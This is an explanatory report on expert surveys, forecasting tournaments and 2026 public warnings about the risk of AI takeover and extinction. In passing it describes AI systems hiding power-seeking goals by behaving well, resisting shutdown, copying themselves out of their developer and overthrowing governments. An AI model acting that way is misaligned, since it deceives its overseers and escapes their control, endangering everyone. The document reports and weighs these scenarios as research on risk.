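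Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by average severity rather than by the chance of catastrophe, and on that measure AI pursuing its own goals is outside the top five. False information is fifth, although the experts thought it less likely than misaligned AI to be catastrophic. They must therefore have expected milder harm from misaligned AI in the cases where it did not lead to catastrophe. They may have expected fairly steady damage from false information, while thinking that AI with its own goals might do rather little by 2030 or might do something terrible, but the published averages cannot confirm this. Most people who fear takeover have in mind a risk of this second kind, which would rank lower by average severity than by the chance of catastrophe.

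The study separates AI pursuing its own goals from dangerous capabilities, two categories that are easy to confuse when quoting it. The first covers systems that act against the goals or values of their designers or users, including by seeking power. The dangerous capabilities category also covers criminals and accidents, so its 21.5% is not an estimate of machine takeover.

An unknown and possibly small part of the 17% is about takeover. A takeover would certainly be catastrophic by the study's definition, but so would a misaligned trading system that lost investors $100 billion without taking control of anything else. The 17% may also leave out some of the concern about takeover, because an expert who was thinking of a rogue AI with a bioweapon might have put part of that risk under dangerous capabilities.

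With mitigation, the panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic and inequality and unemployment 11%, compared with 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. It is surprising that the energy use of data centres ranked above misaligned AI, but this may be partly because of who answered. The experts rated only risks they claimed expertise in, and just 34 claimed it for environmental harm, compared with 125 for misaligned AI. Each probability therefore came largely from people who had chosen to study that risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried. The top-three question avoids this problem because everyone saw every risk. Misaligned AI did poorly there too, so its modest position is probably not due to who rated which risks.

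The drop from 17% to 9% is one of the largest in the study. The experts may consider misaligned AI fairly easy to mitigate, or the drop may be large because risks with high starting values had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations. The study also did not define "pragmatic" mitigation in detail, so one expert may have imagined a few company policies and another an international treaty.

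### What specialists in existential risk think

All three surveys included many people who have never worked on takeover. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed people who had, asking researchers in AI safety and governance about five ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Two of the five were forms of misaligned AI takeover. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes both. In the first, one or a few superintelligent systems appear unexpectedly and use far more advanced technology than ours to pursue goals that nobody has tested. The second, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, does not require a sudden leap. Developers keep the systems that seem to do what they want and discard the others. A system with a hidden goal of gaining power has reason to behave well, because good behaviour keeps it running and puts it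 in charge of important resources. Over time, systems like this may be among those that run the world, and nobody can tell which they are.

The other three scenarios were a gradual loss of control as AI pursues targets that are easy to measure but not quite what people want, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. The researchers, who study AI catastrophe for a living, disagreed a great deal about which of the five was most likely, and no scenario stood out, including a machine seizing power.

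A newer survey supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, polled attendees before it began. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

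These numbers are much higher than those from ordinary AI researchers, but the question did not mention AI, so nuclear war and pandemics counted as well. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad.

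The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of jobs.

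Safety leaders could give rogue AI a low score and still fear it, because the question asked where the next dollar or researcher should go, and much of the field already works on misaligned AI. One respondent explained that all the dangers on the list deserved far more support, and that their answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Some respondents may also have imagined a growing budget, which let them favor more of everything, while others imagined a fixed one and had to cut something. With only 59 answers, an average of −0.14 is hardly distinguishable from zero.

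The stronger result, +0.78 for human takeover, drew a different objection. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then polled them after giving them essays in which prominent members of the same circle called for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. This answers the complaint about the essays reasonably well, but not the one about the invitations. The poll is decent evidence of what one influential network wanted to fund in early 2026, but weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

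None of these specialists had to say how violent a takeover would be. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with around a 25% chance of literal extinction. By this estimate, most takeovers would leave survivors, so a specialist who gives a 25% probability of "extinction or disempowerment" might give a much lower one for extinction alone.

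### Knowledge or self-selection

Specialists in AI safety are more worried than other AI researchers, and either knowledge or self-selection could be the reason.

The survey by Field shows where the groups disagree. These are the average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for the statements that bear most closely on takeover:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
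|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

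The last row shows that safety researchers were only slightly more likely than everyone else to agree that advanced AI will want to survive and to control things, an idea central to most takeover stories. The two groups differed much more on whether people could simply switch such a system off, and on how soon it might exist. Field surveyed only about ten safety researchers, so the exact averages are unreliable, but the gap on the off switch is large enough to take seriously.

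Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to think catastrophic risks are overstated, want AGI sooner, and know less about AI safety ideas. People in the second see future AI as an agent that may be beyond control, and know more about those ideas.

In Field's results, the people who know least about the arguments for danger worry least. By contrast, 55% of the 671 AI researchers who got the question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

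But knowing a term is not the same as having considered the argument behind it. A sceptic might have thought carefully about whether a machine would resist shutdown and never have come across the phrase "instrumental convergence". That phrase and "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) are terms used by people who take the danger seriously, so a link between knowing them and being worried doesn't show that learning them makes people worry. Field's most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with technical ideas in machine learning, so either side could call the other uninformed.

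General expertise in AI doesn't seem to affect researchers' concern much. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes from machines that outdo people at everything. The figure was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% among those with more than 10,000. It was modestly lower, at 48%, only among those with twenty or more years in their current field. If knowledge produces concern, it must be knowledge of the safety arguments in particular.

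In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. On the long-run question, the paper reports a median of 5% for both groups, but it also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a group's median cannot be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%. Researchers who have thought more do seem to be more concerned, but it is unclear by how much. Grace and colleagues also point out that concern may just as easily lead researchers to think more about the question.

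On the extinction question, the researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, much closer to the 5% of those who had hardly thought about it than to the summit's 25%. The comparison is rough, because the summit's question covered all causes, had a deadline of 2100 and was asked more than two years later, and because thinking "a lot" about a subject is not the same as specializing in it. Still, it suggests that thinking about the subject doesn't fully explain the gap between specialists and everyone else, and that self-selection accounts for part of it.

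Expectations about AI progress may matter more than either. Safety researchers were far more likely than others to think that current methods could lead to AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, where 5% of those who believed that AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was five times as likely as the first to name hype. Even people who don't know the term "instrumental convergence" can see that a machine must be very capable before it can overpower humanity, and those who think such a machine is a fantasy have little reason to study what it would do.

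If expectations drive concern, researchers should become more worried as capable AI gets closer, but the evidence for this is mixed so far. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more existential risk, but the correlation between the expected year and the risk was weak (−0.25). In the AI Impacts surveys, worry did not rise between 2022 and 2023, although researchers came to expect highly capable AI much sooner.

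## Forecasting tournaments that compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics

Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover AI alone, so they can't show whether someone who gives it a 5% chance of ending humanity would say the same of nuclear war. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked people about AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, using the same definitions of disaster for each, and paid them to debate their answers. Superforecasters considered AI the most likely of the three to cause human extinction, but nuclear weapons the most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for almost everything, and few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

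### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk. The organisers recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, so the sample was not random. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, but the tournament's "AI experts" were probably closer to specialists in AI risk than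 to the published machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed.

Participants first wrote their forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Later the superforecasters and experts met and tried to persuade each other. Each team wrote up the best argument for its median forecast and the case for higher and lower numbers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

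Good forecasts of extinction are hard to reward. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to reward, and if it survives until 2100, we will learn very little about who was right. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction a 3% chance gives survival 97%, and one who gives extinction 0.38% gives survival 99.62%, so survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were organisers, had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* in March 2022 that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find.

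For outcomes after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and closer guesses earned higher scores. People could hold an unusual opinion without losing points, as long as they knew it was unusual. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

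### What the two groups predicted

In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. Neither definition would cover a takeover in which an AI killed 400 million people and ruled the survivors forever.

The medians for 2100 below come from three accounts of the results. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, covers AI; the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* covers nuclear weapons; and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers pathogens.

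| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The expert forecasts in each row come from a different group of specialists: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only seven for pathogens. Those seven gave engineered pathogens a higher probability of causing human extinction than the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons. But when Williams pools all the experts, pathogens rank last of the three. The organisers also asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in a separate survey, outside the debate, because they worried that participants might think up something dangerous.

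The superforecaster columns are easier to compare, because mostly the same people answered every question. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe implies that roughly one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes, though this method is only approximate. A nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and spare remote islands. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may have drawn the highest extinction estimates because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

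If that is what participants had in mind, the extinction figures for AI partly reflect fear of a violent attack. But participants forecast only whether AI would cause extinction, not how. Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments includes AI systems that use bioweapons or strike first to avoid shutdown, but also systems that use up resources people need or fight each other while humans die in the crossfire. The 0.38% and 3% forecasts cover all of these scenarios, and nobody gave a separate probability for violence.

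The gap between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI in percentage points, but not in relative terms. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was about seven for nuclear weapons and a hundred for engineered pathogens. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so part of the disagreement may be about how likely catastrophes are in general rather than about AI.

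The two groups agreed much more closely on where resources should go. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The one exception was a question that asked participants to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second on this question. They may have thought that AI was a smaller problem than nuclear risk but a more neglected one.

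### An older comparison by Toby Ord

Two years before the tournament, the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates of existential risks in *The Precipice*. He gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over roughly the next century, compared with 3.3% for engineered pandemics, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for natural pandemics. He put the total risk from all causes at about one in six.

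Ord's estimates are one scholar's judgments from 2020, and they cover existential catastrophes in general, not just extinction. He considered engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Both put AI first, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. Ord's broader definition might explain some of this difference, since a machine takeover can destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone.

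*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that even Ord's 0.01% estimate for natural pandemics needs solid justification, because nobody thinks that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a lower figure, while its biology experts gave the same 0.01% as Ord, though for extinction rather than existential catastrophe.

### Why debate barely narrowed the gap

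Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though both had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Some of the reasons were practical. McCluskey complained that the organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 questions each, when a few central ones about AI deserved most of the time. Other participants described slow exchanges of written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more ready to believe in extinction.

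A lack of data probably mattered more. Natural epidemics have killed more than 1% of humanity within five years often enough for participants to estimate a historical rate, which several teams calculated implied a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Superforecasters ended lower, at about 4%, and biology experts at about 8%, mostly because of modern medicine. For nuclear war, participants could at least argue about Cold War near misses and models of nuclear winter. AI had no comparable record. Many superforecasters saw its recent progress as the latest hype in a field with a long history of it, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look more closely.

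McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. After the tournament, the institute tested a similar idea by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts therefore remained far more pessimistic even when both groups assumed very capable AI.

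Hadshar may be mistaken in concluding that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction *from AI*. As Hadshar quotes it, the new question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament itself, the median estimate for extinction from all causes was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Both groups gave the same figures when told to assume AGI, so the assumption may have changed their estimates very little.

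### Searching for the questions that divide them

The institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

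The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The collapse had to leave fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy, so many takeovers with survivors would not count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

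The main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding them would worry the sceptics, while not finding them by 2030 would reassure the others. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points between their forecasts by only about 1.2 points.

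The effect is small partly because people's estimates already reflect what they expect to learn. In one of the institute's examples, a worried participant whose estimate is 25% gives some event a 20% chance of happening. The estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't, so the weighted average is still 25%. If two people both expected one test to settle their argument, they would already disagree less.

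The two sides also wanted different evidence, so what persuaded one group might well not persuade the other. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and research on it. The sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies, or of AI systems seeking power and doing harm.

The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid death of everyone very unlikely. The worried participants started from the history of species, in which more intelligent arrivals have often wiped out less intelligent species, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor way to predict the future. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and they lead to such different forecasts that a few years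 of evidence about AI can do little to reduce the disagreement.

The sceptics also thought AI would probably become highly capable. Their median chance of AI outperforming humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the worried group. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

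The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes. These included intentional extinction, which is close to violent takeover, but also accidental extinction, misuse and a future of very low human well-being. Many sceptics found even their own low estimates for this century worryingly high. One said that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

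### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each date separately) had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened:

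| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Expecting fast change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also made a larger overestimate than the superforecasters of how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

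The AI results are a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to raise the 0.38% estimate. Extinction also depends on whether capable systems would attack people and could kill everyone, and a mathematics test is no evidence about either. The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts for 2024 and their estimates of long-run risk by 2100.

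People with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI, and the equivalent superforecasters gave 0.088%. But that fifth of AI experts was only five people, so the result is weak support for the sceptics. Superforecasters also scored higher overall only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought. They are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, which may be enough to explain their advantage.

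### Newer forecasts

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform open to the public, raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. A proportional increase would have raised the tournament superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%. But the few participants the institute contacted again in May 2023 mostly kept their old numbers. Metaculus is also popular with people who already worry about existential risk, which may explain why its estimates started higher.

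Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from experts (AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers), superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

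In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

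| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's 10% estimate for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed. This suggests that the tournament's AI experts were unusually worried. It doesn't show that experts have become less worried since then, because the panel consists of different people.

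The panel expected smaller disasters to be far more common. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They most often thought of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They considered this much more likely than the AI catastrophe, but it would be much less deadly and could happen without AI helping anyone seize permanent control.

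The panel also estimated how much of the risk of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity this century comes from AI. The median expert put AI's share at about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main dangers that don't involve AI as substantial risks of their own. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear war, the first group might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe, even though no machine had tried to take over, while the second might count them as a nuclear one.

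## Public estimates and warnings by people who build AI

Surveys and tournaments mostly report averages of anonymous answers. Some people who build AI have warned about the risk under their own names, and in the autumn of 2026 several gave higher estimates and much shorter timelines than most surveyed experts had. These warnings are good evidence that some people inside the leading companies are seriously worried, but they don't show how common that worry is, and few of them specify whether machines would use force.

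### One sentence, many threats

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

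The organisers kept the text short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to publicise how many experts shared that concern. A longer text would have had to explain how AI might kill everyone, and people who disagreed with the explanation might not have signed.

The one-sentence statement suited people who feared a machine seizing power, but also those who feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke of "numerous pathways" to disaster. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that one of them was people using AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. The signatories also included specialists in nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, who may well have had dangers from their own fields in mind.

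A researcher could sign the sentence without thinking extinction likely, because it gives no probability and "alongside" does not mean "as likely as". Even someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.5% could sign in good conscience, since a 0.5% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 40 million deaths on average. Joining an AI safety panel isn't proof that somebody thinks extinction likely either. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be, and that until recently he had worried more about climate change. He calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

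### What *Pacing the Frontier* leaves out

A second joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, later put the number at about 1,337. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta AI.

The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and see "a real risk" that progress then outpaces people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that nobody could currently do so, even if everyone agreed to, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

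The statement is about loss of control and does not mention takeover, extinction or killing. Some signatories seem to have had other worries too. In the personal comments published with it, Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, pointed to AI agents that find and exploit software flaws, which could allow large-scale cyberattacks. Micah Carroll of OpenAI mentioned both misuse and misalignment. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, came closest to fearing for everyone's life, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which people must coordinate to survive.

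More than a thousand employees, including some of the most senior people in the industry, therefore wanted the option of slowing down. The number of them who expect machines to seize power could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all.

### The warnings of September 2026

The more alarming statements began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

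Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In Coxon's account, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

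Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another of Coxon's posts, which Scribner quotes, says that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Taken literally, that puts AI above nuclear weapons and research on dangerous viruses. In a television interview the next day, Coxon was less scared of what models could already do than of people using AI to make AI more intelligent.

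Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's post about the end of the decade. In a reply collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

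Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low. Maxwell also presents the 10% as the chance of disaster "without proper safeguards", but the original post has no such condition. The condition matters because someone who put the risk at 10% without safeguards, but expected strong safeguards, would give a much lower overall figure.

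Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid the many ways AI could go badly. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that in October Turner put the chance of this happening within ten years at one in three, and added that nobody would have to tell an AI to do it.

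### Three sets of numbers from Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano has given the most detailed warnings, and they show how much an estimate depends on the outcome it refers to. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

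In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano argues that AI systems may soon do all AI research themselves. Each improvement would then produce better researchers, so six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. Companies also train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. Christiano writes that "most people could die" if people lose control of a superintelligence.

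In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give only about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the annual risk to rise. He also warned that the numbers express a personal belief and do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

The estimates were higher two months later. In a public lecture in Toronto on 10 November, Christiano saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would disrupt the listeners' normal lives within a year, either because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). On a podcast released on 16 November, Christiano described the chance of a takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (transcript in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

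Some of the increase was probably a real change of mind. Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). But the three estimates were also for different outcomes. An attempted takeover that failed but wrecked the power grid would count towards the 20% and not the 10%. And "more like 10% than 1%" sounds like a rough estimate. Christiano's 4% in September was already closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio.

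Christiano also said in the lecture that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he expected "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Wilkins presents this as a forecast for the next year or so, but the quoted sentence gives no timeframe. On the podcast, Christiano gave only about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, so his takeover estimate probably covers a longer period.

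Headlines about the lecture mostly featured another remark, which Gibbs (2026) quotes in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano told the audience that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The word "accident" is confusing because Christiano was discussing systems that might try to take over. A takeover would be accidental in the sense that the engineers had intended something else, though the system would be acting deliberately.

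*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario that Christiano described on the podcast. A swarm of rogue agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself to computers outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. This takeover is deliberate but not necessarily violent, because a government might surrender to threats or lose control of all its computers. The 10% estimate does not specify how many people would be hurt.

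Christiano's warning is more informative than another from someone who was always sure of disaster, because it marks a change in his view. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, describes him as someone who had long believed in gradual, safe progress.

### The estimates side by side

The table below compares these figures with those of other well-known people. Scribner collected the figures for Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI; Roman Yampolskiy, a safety scientist; and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded AMI Labs.

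| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Is force specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None | No |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | No |
| Elon Musk | Reported September 2026 | About 20% | p(doom) | None | No |
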